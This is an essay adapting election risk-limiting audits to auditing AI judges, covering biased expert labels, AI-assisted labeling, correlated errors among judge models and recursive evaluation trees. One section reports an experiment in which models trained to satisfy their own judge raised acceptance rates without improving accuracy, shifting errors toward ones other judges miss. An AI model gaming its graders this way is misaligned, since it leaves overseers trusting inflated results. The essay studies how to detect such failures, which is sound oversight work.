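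Stark calls paper records trustworthy if a full hand count would show the true winners. Appel and Stark point out that auditing untrustworthy paper can do harm. If the machines reported the right winner but the paper shows a different one, a full hand count will replace the right outcome with a wrong one.

Like an election audit, an audit of AI verdicts needs a *trusted record*, a set of items and expert labels that would show the true outcome if counted completely and correctly. Unlike paper ballots, most expert labels do not exist until the auditors ask for them, so the auditors help create the record they rely on.

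### Checking the record first

Officials should establish that the paper ballots are trustworthy before they draw a sample. Appel and Stark describe the steps of this check, called a *compliance audit*. The last column of the table suggests analogous steps for AI evaluations.

| Check | Election | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Ballots sent to a polling place equal those returned voted, spoiled and unused | Questions given to the models equal those judged, failed and withdrawn |
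| Eligibility | Every valid ballot counts once, and no others count | The rules for including questions are older than the results |
| Custody | Numbered seals, access logs, two staff members with any unsecured ballots | Hashes of the questions, answers and labels, and a log of changes |
| Process | Equipment logs, voters' complaints | Labeling instructions, experts' qualifications and complaints |

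Officials should take these counts from the physical paper, as they do for the ballot manifest, because workers sometimes scan a box twice or forget one. Organizers of an AI evaluation should likewise build the list of items from the original question file, not from the judge's output.

The list must also be final before anyone sees the verdicts. Suppose B wins by 5,200 to 4,800, and the organizers then decide that 500 of the questions B won are ambiguous and withdraw them. A now leads by 4,800 to 4,700, and an audit of the remaining 9,500 questions would properly confirm A as the winner. Auditors can allow for missing verdicts by assuming the worst about them, but only if the questions are still on the list. The models' answers must stay fixed too, or the experts may judge different text from what the AI judge saw.

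### When a machine marks the ballot

Election experts disagree about whether a ballot printed by a computer can be trusted. A *ballot-marking device* is a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot showing the voter's choices. It helps voters who cannot easily mark paper by hand or who need another language. But a hacked or faulty device can print the wrong name, and only the voter can notice the error, because a hand count relies on what was printed.

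Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested whether voters notice when a machine prints a wrong choice on their ballot. They set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries, where 241 people voted on machines that changed one race on every printout. Without prompting, 40 percent of participants looked over their ballots and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, conclude that most voters can check a printout accurately but most do not try.

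Appel and Stark calculate that if a hacked device alters 5 percent of the votes and 7 percent of the affected voters notice and correct the error, 4.65 percent of the votes stay altered. About 1 voter in 285 would complain, and officials could not tell whether the device or the voter had made the mistake. Appel and Stark therefore reject machine-marked ballots as a basis for audits. Voters make mistakes with pens too, but *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) notes that only the devices can also be hacked or have bugs.

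Others think officials can manage the risk. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) argues that suitable auditing procedures can give officials confidence in the devices while voters keep the benefits. Bernhard and colleagues found that when poll workers reminded people to check their printouts, the share who reported the error rose to 14 percent on average. It reached 73 percent among people who also carried a written list of candidates and voted for everyone on it. The researchers still consider hand-marked ballots the safest choice until devices prove verifiable in real elections.

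The dispute affects how much Georgia's audits can establish, because the state uses these devices in all its polling places. Its official count relies on a QR code printed on each ballot. Lawmakers had set a July 2026 deadline for ending that practice but postponed the change until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). People who check the printed names by hand can catch a QR code that doesn't match them, but not a name that doesn't match the voter's choice. The same limit applies to an audit of ballot images from the state's June 2026 runoff. The Citizen's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reports that no errors came from the devices' ballots, which seems to favor the devices. Printed names are easier to read than pen marks, but a wrong name is as legible in an image as the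 right one, so the audit couldn't detect that kind of error.

### What can go wrong with an expert label

Paper ballots are rarely ambiguous. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, officials could not interpret about 1 vote in 10,000. Expert labels are much less clear, and the remedy depends on the kind of problem.

**Random mistakes** mostly cost time. Suppose A's answer is really better on 56 percent of the questions, but hurried experts choose the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whichever model deserves to win. The share of labels for A is then

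0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.1 = 0.548,

so the margin shrinks from 12 to 9.6 percent. A polling audit needs about 56 percent more labels, or 650 instead of 416. In general, random mistakes at a rate r multiply the margin by 1 − 2r.

Expert errors do more harm to comparison audits, because auditors cannot distinguish an expert's mistake from the judge's. If the judge and the experts each err on 10 percent of the questions, independently and equally in both directions, they disagree on 18 percent. At a 12 percent margin, an audit using the best constant bet then needs about 480 checks instead of 186.

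Having three experts vote on every question would cut the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent, if they err independently. A polling audit would then need about 470 questions, but more than 1,000 labels, even if the third expert votes only when the first two disagree. It is more efficient to ask one expert about each of 650 questions, which takes only 650 labels.

Honest disagreement does not go away when experts take more care. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses language questions, each labeled by 100 people, and cites research showing that people's disagreements on such questions are systematic. Auditors must therefore decide how to combine opinions before they draw a sample. Suppose 51 percent of experts prefer A on each of 6,000 questions, and 10 percent prefer A on each of the other 4,000. A wins by 6,000 to 4,000 if the majority decides each question, but gets only 34.6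 percent of the vote if every opinion counts equally.

The second definition is much easier to audit, because auditors can ask one randomly chosen expert about each sampled question and the labels will be right on average. Under the majority rule, when experts split 51 to 49 on a question, one expert's opinion is almost no evidence of which answer the majority holds.

Some questions have **more than one acceptable answer**, which is a problem if experts have to pick a winner. Suppose A and B answer 2,000 questions equally well, and of the other 8,000, B does better on 4,100 and A on 3,900. If experts must choose and tend to prefer the longer answer, they might give A 1,400 of the 2,000 draws. A would then win by 5,300 to 4,700. Letting experts record a draw prevents this.

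**Questions that experts cannot answer** are safe to include only if auditors count them against the reported winner, as they do with missing ballots. If experts cannot answer 5 percent of the questions each model won in the running example, A's share under this count falls from 56 to 53.2 percent. If they cannot answer about 11 percent, A's share falls below half, and even a full expert review cannot confirm A as the winner.

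### Mistakes that favor one model

One-sided mistakes can make an audit confirm the wrong winner. Suppose B's answers are really better on 52 percent of the questions, but the experts are too impressed by long answers. They wrongly choose A on 15 percent of the questions that B should win, and never make the opposite mistake. The share of labels for A is then

0.48 + 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.558.

A's true share is 48 percent, but if the AI judge reported a win for A, a polling audit would confirm it after about 445 labels on average. Collecting more labels would only make the auditors more confident in the wrong winner. An ordinary 95 percent interval for A's share would run from about 51 to 61 percent with 400 labels, and from 54 to 57 percent with 4,000.

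A full expert review would not help, because it would also find that A won. If the judge had correctly reported that B won, the review would overturn that outcome, which is the harm that Appel and Stark warn about. In a close contest, a small bias is enough to change the result. Here, experts need to give A just under 4 percent of the questions that B should win.

The risk limit holds however biased the AI judge is, but it gives no such protection against biased labels.

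### Experts who use AI

Labeling is slow, so a company may want an AI system to draft each label for an expert to approve. The expert, much like a voter with a printout, can then find an error but may not check for one.

An audit can confirm the wrong winner even if the experts defer to the AI on only a minority of its errors. Suppose B really won by 5,200 to 4,800, but the AI judge wrongly gave 900 questions to A and 100 to B. If the experts see the judge's verdicts and accept half of its errors of each kind, their labels will show A winning by 5,200 to 4,800. Their labels would still favor A if they accepted just over a quarter of each kind.

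Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a small example of how much blind human coding can add. They used an AI assistant to record how 114 studies of self-improving AI systems had tested their claims. A person who had not seen the AI's entries then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The person and the AI disagreed on 177 of the 900 entries they compared, and a third reader, who did not know which entries came from the AI, sided with the person in 174 cases. If the person had only approved the AI's entries, more of its errors would probably have survived. The third reader looked only at disagreements, so any error that the person and the AI shared went unnoticed.

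### When the auditor shares the judge's bias

Chen and colleagues also analyze what happens when an AI system improves by pleasing one judge and another grader then audits the improvement. Let b be the amount by which the first judge overrates a system, and let λ measure how strongly the audit grader shares this bias. If the audit grader's other errors average zero, then

audited gain − true gain = λ × (expected b of the final system − b of the initial system).

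Suppose the first judge overrates the initial system by 2 points and the final one by 12. A grader whose errors are unrelated to the first judge's has a λ of 0 and measures the gain correctly on average. A grader with a λ of 0.5 overstates the gain by 5 points, and the first judge, used again, has a λ of 1 and overstates it by 10. Fresh questions do not remove this bias, because it comes from the grading.

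Their main evidence is an experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Small Qwen3 models answered grade-school math problems, judged their own answers without an answer key, and learned to produce answers they would accept. Zhou measured their true accuracy with an answer key hidden from the models. In the main test, the share of answers accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent.

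Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers produced before the training and 55 percent of those produced afterwards. The training had evidently shifted the errors toward ones that unrelated judges also miss. The experiment is an extreme case, because Zhou kept the models from reasoning step by step, which lowered their accuracy. When they could reason, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

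When Zhou told an AI judge to recompute the solution while looking at a proposed answer, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 percent. This supports having experts write down their own answers before they read anyone else's, although Zhou tested AI judges, not people. Committing first helps only if the judge or expert can solve the problem.

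Using another company's AI model as the "expert" is therefore risky. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91 to 93 percent accurate on a set of preference questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among six leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. The errors of leading models and much weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker models were right about two thirds of the time.

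A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models are worth about 1.4 judges. This number describes how precisely a panel estimates an average, not how often its majority is right.

Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On the 319 questions where all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. An audit that used unanimous AI verdicts as labels would have an error rate of about 9 percent on those questions, and the errors would not necessarily fall evenly on both sides.

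Chen and colleagues note that auditors can estimate λ only by comparison with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a panel of experts or an executable test. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as self-improving, 25 involved open-ended tasks. Of these 25, only one used human raters alone for its audit, 15 combined several kinds of grader, four used an AI judge alone, and five reported no audit beyond the tasks used in development.

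### When nobody can supply the labels

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge. A guarantee about AI judgments would be most valuable for such work, but trusted labels for it are also the hardest to get. If experts cannot judge the items even with unlimited time, a larger sample does not help.

This objection rules out a direct transfer of the method to the hardest cases. There are several ways to keep part of it.

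Auditors can check only the subtasks that experts understand. For example, experts may be able to verify the quotations in a long legal analysis but not its conclusion. The audit can then limit the risk of a wrong claim about the quotations. Whether this is also evidence about the conclusion depends on how the conclusion relies on the quotations.

Auditors can also ask several experts each question and take the majority answer, which reduces mistakes that the experts make independently. In the example where experts wrongly give A 15 percent of B's questions, a majority of three would reduce this to about 6 percent, and A would still win with 51.2 percent. A majority of five would reduce it to 2.7 percent, and B would correctly win with 50.6 percent. But if the same long answers mislead every expert, a panel of 100 would make the same mistakes as one. Experts from different backgrounds who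 work separately and without AI help are more likely to err independently, but auditors cannot assume that they do.

Auditors can also mix in tasks with known answers, as Zhou did with the hidden answer key. If experts choose A on 60 of 400 planted questions where B is known to be better, the auditors have found the 15 percent bias and should not rely on the labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find the errors that AI judges share. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical model that can estimate how far AI graders differ from human ones, though it treats the human grades as the reference. Questions with known answers tend to be easier or more clear-cut than the rest, so experts who do well on them may still fail on the questions that matter. Good results on planted tasks are therefore evidence about the labels, but they do not extend the risk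 limit to the truth.

The remaining option is to claim less. Stark notes that an audit of machine-marked ballots can limit the risk only if "correct outcome" means whatever the paper shows. Auditors of AI verdicts can similarly report that experts would have preferred A, without claiming that A is better. This guarantee is exact if the claim specifies the experts, their instructions and how their labels are combined. Some guarantees for AI judges cover even less. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) limit the effect of measured biases on a judge's scores. They define the ideal judgment as the one the same judge would give without those biases, and they state that it need not be correct.

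Whether the narrower claim is enough depends on what the user wants to know. If a publisher asks which of two models' summaries its editors prefer, the editors' opinion is the answer, just as a voter is the authority on their own vote. But if a hospital asks which model recommends safer doses, its doctors' opinion is only evidence. An audit can establish what the doctors would say about 10,000 recommendations, but the hospital needs other evidence, such as patient outcomes, to find out whether the doctors are right.

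## Why recursive evaluations are harder to audit than vote counts

One mistake has a limited effect on a vote count, so a clear lead can be false only if many verdicts are wrong. A random sample is unlikely to miss them all. In a recursive evaluation, one mistake in a leaf (the smallest kind of subtask) may change the final verdict at the root, and a random sample will probably miss it.

### How few wrong leaves can change the root

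Suppose an AI system splits a large computer program into 243 parts, judges each one, and reports that the program is safe because it found every part safe. If it wrongly passed even one unsafe part, that report is wrong. Auditors who check n parts at random find a single such error with probability n/243, so they have to check 231 of the 243 parts for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Even with an accurate judge, whose "safe" verdicts each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of the 243 is wrong. A report that the program is unsafe is much easier to confirm, because an expert only has to look at one part that the AI marked unsafe and agree.

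Other trees are less fragile. Suppose each verdict is the majority of the three below it, so that 243 leaves produce 81 verdicts, those produce 27, and so on through five levels up to the root. If every leaf is marked "safe", the root can be wrong only if at least two of the three verdicts below it are wrong, and the same holds at each level down to the leaves. An error at the root therefore requires at least 2⁵ = 32 wrong leaves in the right places, compared with at least 122 in a flat majority vote on the same 243 leaves.

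| How the leaves combine | Wrong leaves needed to change the root | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All must be safe | 1 | 231 |
| Majorities of three, five levels | 32 | 21 |
| One flat majority | 122 | 5 |

These small samples are conclusive only if experts agree with every verdict they check. If they find errors, whether the root is wrong depends on where the errors fall. Forty wrong leaves scattered at random through the majority tree would almost never change the root, but the same number could change it if the AI misjudges one kind of code and that code is concentrated in the branches that decide the root. In deeper trees, a smaller share of wrong leaves can change the root. With ten levels, 1,024 of the 59,049 leaves, or 1.7 percent, can be enough.

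The position of leaves can also help the auditors. If experts confirm 32 leaves in the right places, the root of the five-level tree is certainly right, even if the other 211 leaves are wrong. When an expert finds a wrong leaf, the auditors check a neighboring one instead. If the AI errs on 10 percent of leaves at random, this takes about 36 checks on average, while certainty about a flat majority takes at least 122.

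### A minimum number of checks

For the tree in which every part must be safe, no clever choice of leaves can save much work. Panda proves a lower bound for GateAudit's problem, where auditors compare two AI agents on a list of tasks. Call a task pivotal if a change in its result alone would change the winner. Any audit with a risk limit α below one half must then check, on average, at least

(1 − 2α) × (number of pivotal tasks).

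Suppose two tables of true results differ only in one pivotal task and therefore have different winners. Auditors who skip that task see the same evidence in both cases and name the same winner, so they are wrong in one of them. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the risk limit, α, in each case, so the chance of skipping the task is at most 2α. At a 5 percent risk limit, auditors must check each pivotal task at least 90 percent of the time.

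This argument doesn't depend on adding up results, so it also applies to trees. When every part must be safe and all 243 leaves look safe, a single unsafe leaf would change the outcome, and the minimum is 219 checks on average. An audit that never changes a correct outcome can err only when the outcome is wrong, which raises the minimum to 95 percent of the leaves. Random sampling requires the same share. Using AI scores to choose which leaves to check can't reduce the number of checks, because even the leaf that looks safest must have a 95 percent chance of being selected.

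The bound is less informative for other trees. No single leaf can change the root of the unanimous majority tree, so the bound is zero, although auditors still need to check some leaves. In the closest possible version of that tree, every verdict on the winning side is decided two to one, and 32 leaves are pivotal. A flat vote of 122 to 121 has 122 pivotal leaves. The minimum is 29 checks for the tree and 110 for the flat vote, so auditing a close tree can take fewer checks than auditing a close vote.

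The argument also assumes that auditors can learn about a leaf only by checking it. If an expert can judge a whole branch directly, or a computer-checked proof rules out errors in some parts of the program, fewer checks may be enough.

### Elections decided in rounds

The closest precedent in elections is *instant-runoff voting*, which Australia uses for its lower house and several US cities use for mayors. Voters rank the candidates. Officials count the first choices, eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat until one candidate remains.

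In instant-runoff voting, a few misread ballots in an early round can change the winner. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) constructs an example with 56,000 ballots. One candidate has 16,005 first choices, a rival has 7,995, and four others have 8,000 each. The supporters of those four all rank the rival second and the leader third. The rival is eliminated first, so the four groups of ballots eventually pass to the leader, who wins. But if machines misread three ballots for one of the four as votes for the rival, that candidate is eliminated first instead. The rival then receives the four groups' ballots in turn and wins by 39,995 to 16,005.

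The obvious way to audit such a count is to confirm every elimination, but this can waste a lot of work. *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) gives an example with about 22,000 ballots in which the two weakest candidates, neither of whom had any chance of winning, have 500 and 499 votes. By the usual formula, a polling audit would need about 13 million draws to confirm which of them was last, so officials would have to count every ballot.

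RAIRE, the method in that paper, doesn't try to confirm the order of eliminations. It looks for a set of assertions that together rule out every order in which someone else wins. In one example, W beats X, Y and Z in a contest with 27,000 ballots. There are 24 possible orders, and 18 of them end with a different winner. Four assertions rule out all 18:

- W has more first choices than there are ballots that favor Z over W. W therefore always outlasts Z.
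- W has more votes than Y when only W, X and Y remain. W therefore reaches the last two.
- W beats X when only those two remain.
- W beats Y when only those two remain.

A polling audit of these assertions needs about 270 ballots at a 5 percent risk limit, compared with 6,750 to confirm every elimination. Auditors test each assertion at the full 5 percent limit because they must confirm all four.

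RAIRE works backward from the end of the count to find a set of assertions that can be audited with few ballots. It takes a possible ending, such as "X wins", and finds the assertion that would rule it out with the fewest ballots. If even that assertion would need many ballots, RAIRE splits the ending into longer ones, such as "X wins and Y comes second", and repeats the search.

Blom and colleagues simulated audits of 26 real elections from the United States and Australia. In 22 of them, RAIRE's polling audits needed about as many ballots as the best simpler method, and in the other four they needed far fewer. For a 2009 city council race in Aspen, Colorado, a comparison audit with RAIRE needed about 254 ballots, while the best alternative needed 2,112 of the 2,544 cast. Contests with margins below 1 percent generally still required a full hand count. These simulations assumed the machines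 had recorded every ballot correctly, and no AI judge could be that accurate.

### Learning which assertions to test

RAIRE chooses its assertions from the machine's records before anyone draws a ballot. If the records are badly wrong, some of the chosen assertions may be false even though the reported winner really won, in which case the audit ends in an unnecessary full count.

AWAIRE, developed by Ek and colleagues, selects which conditions to test during the audit and can work without cast vote records. It starts from the elimination orders that would produce a different winner. Each order requires several conditions to hold, such as X having more votes than W when only those two remain, so evidence against any one condition is evidence against the order. AWAIRE keeps one stake for each order and places each new bet against the condition that earlier ballots contradict most strongly.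 Because each bet depends only on earlier ballots, Ville's inequality still applies. The audit confirms the winner once the stake against every one of these orders has reached 1/α.

The next table shows average samples for five contests in New South Wales at a 1 percent risk limit.

| Margin | Ballots cast | RAIRE, accurate records | AWAIRE, no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3% | 48,138 | 34 | 65 |
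| 10.1% | 46,533 | 230 | 320 |
| 5.2% | 44,011 | 876 | 1,130 |
| 2.4% | 46,236 | 4,260 | 5,217 |
| 0.4% | 47,208 | 31,371 | 32,534 |

Auditing without records requires few extra ballots in wide contests and a modest percentage more in close ones. AWAIRE, which can work without records, has the advantage over RAIRE when the records are wrong. In a contest with 46,644 ballots and a 1.65 percent margin, RAIRE needed 7,875 ballots with accurate records. It needed almost every ballot when the candidates' names in the records were scrambled so that the true runner-up seemed to have been eliminated earlier. AWAIRE needed between 14,229 and 15,929 ballots with the same false records and 9,821 with none. This ability to recover from false records would matter more for AI judges, which may reach the right root judgment even when many leaf judgments are wrong.

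The original software handled at most six candidates because it separately tracked every elimination order that would produce a different winner. There are 600 such orders with six candidates and about 10⁷³ with 55. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2024) solved this by starting from the last round. The new software first tests who could have won that round, then considers earlier rounds only for candidates it cannot yet rule out. It handled real contests with up to 36 candidates and artificial ones with 55. Auditors of an evaluation tree could similarly start at the root and enter only the branches that could still change the verdict.

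### Elections with several winners

Contests for several seats are even harder to audit. Under the *single transferable vote*, a candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus passes to the voters' next choices at a reduced weight. The weight depends on when the candidate reached the quota, so the order in which candidates are elected or eliminated can matter even among those who are certain to win or lose.

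In *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2025), Blom, Ek and colleagues looked for assertions sufficient to verify the winners of 513 Scottish council contests where somebody reached the quota in the first round. They could verify all the winners in 58 percent of the three-seat contests but only 32 percent of the four-seat ones. Most of the remaining audits were partial. For example, they could verify two of the three winners in another 29 percent of the three-seat contests. A partial result could be useful for an AI evaluation too, since auditors might confirm that a program is secure without confirming the overall verdict on it.

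*Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) presents a more general method. It maps every sequence of events that could have occurred if the tallies in each round were off by some number of votes. If every path through the map leads to the same winners, auditors only have to confirm that the true count follows one of those paths. In a 2024 city council race in Portland, Oregon, two candidates tied for last place with 1,141 votes each. Confirming which of them should have been eliminated first would take a full recount, but the map includes both possibilities, and both lead to the same winners.

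The counting rule itself can decide whether an audit is feasible. In a 2012 Scottish contest, Henry Anderson reached the quota with 0.37 of a vote to spare. If he had fallen short, he would have reached it later with a larger surplus, and a different candidate would have taken the last seat. Heitzmann shows that under the Meek rule, which keeps recalculating the weights so that timing doesn't matter, the closest margin that auditors need to check is about 47 votes. (The Meek rule would also have elected that other candidate.)

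Designers of AI evaluations can similarly choose to have every level of a tree pass up the average score of its equally large branches instead of a yes or no. The root is then the average of the leaves, so each leaf has a small, bounded influence and a standard audit works. However, an average can hide one fatal flaw.

In *STV Audit Graphs* (2026), Heitzmann tested the maps on 26 real elections after adding errors to 2 percent of the ballot records. An exact test that auditors can stop at any time succeeded in only eight. An approximate test with a fixed sample size failed in one, a contest decided by 21 votes. For the six-seat Senate election in the Australian state of Victoria, the approximate test needed about 20,500 ballots, or 0.5 percent of the total. The main difficulty was the number of plausible paths, which can grow very rapidly in contests with 20 or more candidates. An AI judge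 that errs on 10 percent of items would be much harder to audit than these ballot records.

### Sufficient assertions for an evaluation tree

The same approach can work for a small evaluation tree. This sketch has not been tried in practice. Suppose a company will replace its current model if a new one meets three conditions:

- It beats the current model on coding questions or on writing questions.
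- More than 99 percent of its answers are harmless.
- It handles each of 12 emergency scenarios correctly.

The harmlessness condition is an assertion about an average. If 99.8 percent of answers are really harmless, a polling audit at a 5 percent risk limit needs about 620 expert labels. The emergency condition needs 12 checks, one for each scenario.

For the "or" condition, auditors can use an idea from AWAIRE. If the condition is false, the new model wins on neither coding nor writing, so bets on both are unfavorable. The auditors put half of the initial stake on each and confirm the condition when the total reaches 20 times that stake. If only the coding bets succeed, they must grow by a factor of 40. With a 12 percent margin on coding, this takes about 510 coding labels instead of 416, plus any labels used for writing, but the auditors don't have to guess beforehand which claim will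 be easier to confirm.

The audit needs roughly 1,150 labels in total, plus those for writing. The risk of confirming a wrong root is still at most 5 percent, because the auditors must confirm all three conditions.

Assertions that are sufficient to prove a result correct can still be too strict. For the five-level majority tree, it is enough to assert that fewer than 32 of the 243 leaves are wrong. Heitzmann describes the corresponding election method, which checks that machines misread fewer ballots than it would take to change the winners. But if the AI errs on 15 percent of leaves, this assertion is false, and the audit ends in a full review even if the errors are scattered in a way that doesn't change the final answer. If it errs on 10 percent, the assertion is true, but confirming it takes roughly 175 checks, compared with about 36 for working through chosen branches.

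More than 600 trillion groups of 32 leaves could change the root of that tree, which is too many for auditors to rule out one by one. They need assertions that each exclude many groups at once, as "W always outlasts Z" excludes many elimination orders.

The approach fails when no fixed rule connects the leaves to the root. In recursive reward modeling, for example, a person reads the assistants' reports and forms an overall judgment. That judgment may be wrong even if every report is right, so auditors have to check the combining steps as well as the leaves. A five-level tree with three branches at every step has 121 combining steps. If auditors drew 20 of the 364 leaves and steps at random, they would have about a 5 percent chance of checking the last step, which determines the root. They should always check that step and sample more lightly at lower levels. Checking existing leaves also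 cannot reveal a subtask that the AI omitted.

### One root or thousands

These difficulties arise in auditing the verdict at a single root. Suppose a company runs a recursive evaluation on each of 10,000 AI-written programs and reports that more than 90 percent are acceptable. Each program's whole tree then corresponds to one ballot. Whatever went wrong inside a tree, its root verdict is either "acceptable" or "not acceptable" and counts once. Because this limits each tree's influence on the total, auditors can draw trees at random and use the standard methods.

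The same applies if the company uses these evaluations to compare two models. With the running example's margin and error rate, a comparison audit again needs about 186 checks, but each check is now of a root.

Experts must be able to judge the roots, which may be slow. If reviewing a whole program takes five hours, 186 reviews take 930 hours. When a fixed rule determines the root, experts can label leaves instead. At five minutes per leaf, labeling all 243 leaves in each of the 186 trees would take about 3,800 hours. If the trees use majorities of three and experts check only the leaves needed to settle each root, the total falls to somewhat over 500 hours.

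Auditing many roots does not show that any particular root is right. A single important decision, such as whether to release a particular AI system, has only one tree, so auditors have to deal with its structure.

### Using one audited level to check the next

When experts can't judge the roots, a company might build trust in stages. Experts audit an AI system on simple tasks, then that system supplies the labels for an audit of harder tasks, and so on. The following argument is calculated from the definitions and hasn't been tested in practice.

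Suppose there are three levels, each with its own reported outcome and an audit at a 5 percent risk limit, and the company stops as soon as a sample fails to confirm an outcome. If a right outcome at one level guarantees correct labels for the next, the chance of accepting a chain that contains a wrong outcome is at most 5 percent, rather than the 15 percent you get by adding the three limits. Every outcome below the lowest wrong one is right, so the auditors at that level have correct labels, and with a fresh random sample they have at most a 5 percent chance of confirming the wrong outcome. The company cannot accept the whole chain unless that audit confirms the outcome.

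If the company corrects a wrong level by a full review and then continues instead of stopping, the audit can still miss a wrong outcome at a later level. With three wrong outcomes and a 5 percent risk limit at each level, the chance that at least one survives can reach 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

The weak point is the assumption that the labels are correct. An audit can confirm an outcome even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, and the next level then uses those verdicts as its labels.

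Let ε be the largest share of labels that may be wrong. Each wrong label can change the winner's lead by two items, so together they can change the margin by up to 2ε. If A leads by a margin v according to the labels, its true margin is at least v − 2ε. The outcome is safe only if

v > 2ε.

Suppose three AI systems judge the same list of questions. Experts check a sample and confirm that system 1 is wrong on fewer than 2 percent of the questions. This takes 149 checks if they find no errors, and about 960 if the true error rate is 1 percent. System 2 disagrees with system 1 on fewer than 2 percent of the questions, so it is wrong on fewer than 4 percent. System 3 then reports a winner, and the auditors use system 2's verdicts as labels.

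| System under audit | Source of labels | Labels that may be wrong | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Experts | 0% | Above 0% |
| System 2 | System 1 | 2% | Above 4% |
| System 3 | System 2 | 4% | Above 8% |

A 12 percent margin is enough for all three levels, but a fourth would need more than 12 percent. If each step allowed an error rate of 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the second level would need a margin above 20 percent and the third above 40 percent. More labels from the same AI system would not reduce the required margins, because they apply even if the system labels every question.

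Because the auditors have to confirm all three claims, the risk for this chain can stay at 5 percent if they fix the thresholds of 2, 2 and 8 percent in advance. If they choose the thresholds after seeing the results, the risks can add up.

The 2ε rule assumes the worst case, in which every wrong label favors the same model. Systems that learn from each other's labels may share biases, so auditors cannot assume a tighter bound.

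The example also makes a more important favorable assumption, that all three systems judge the same questions. If experts can label those questions, they could audit system 3 directly, without the chain. A company needs the chain only when the tasks at higher levels are too hard for experts. An error rate measured on the easier tasks may not hold for the harder ones. If it doesn't, the auditors have no sound value of ε to put into the formula.
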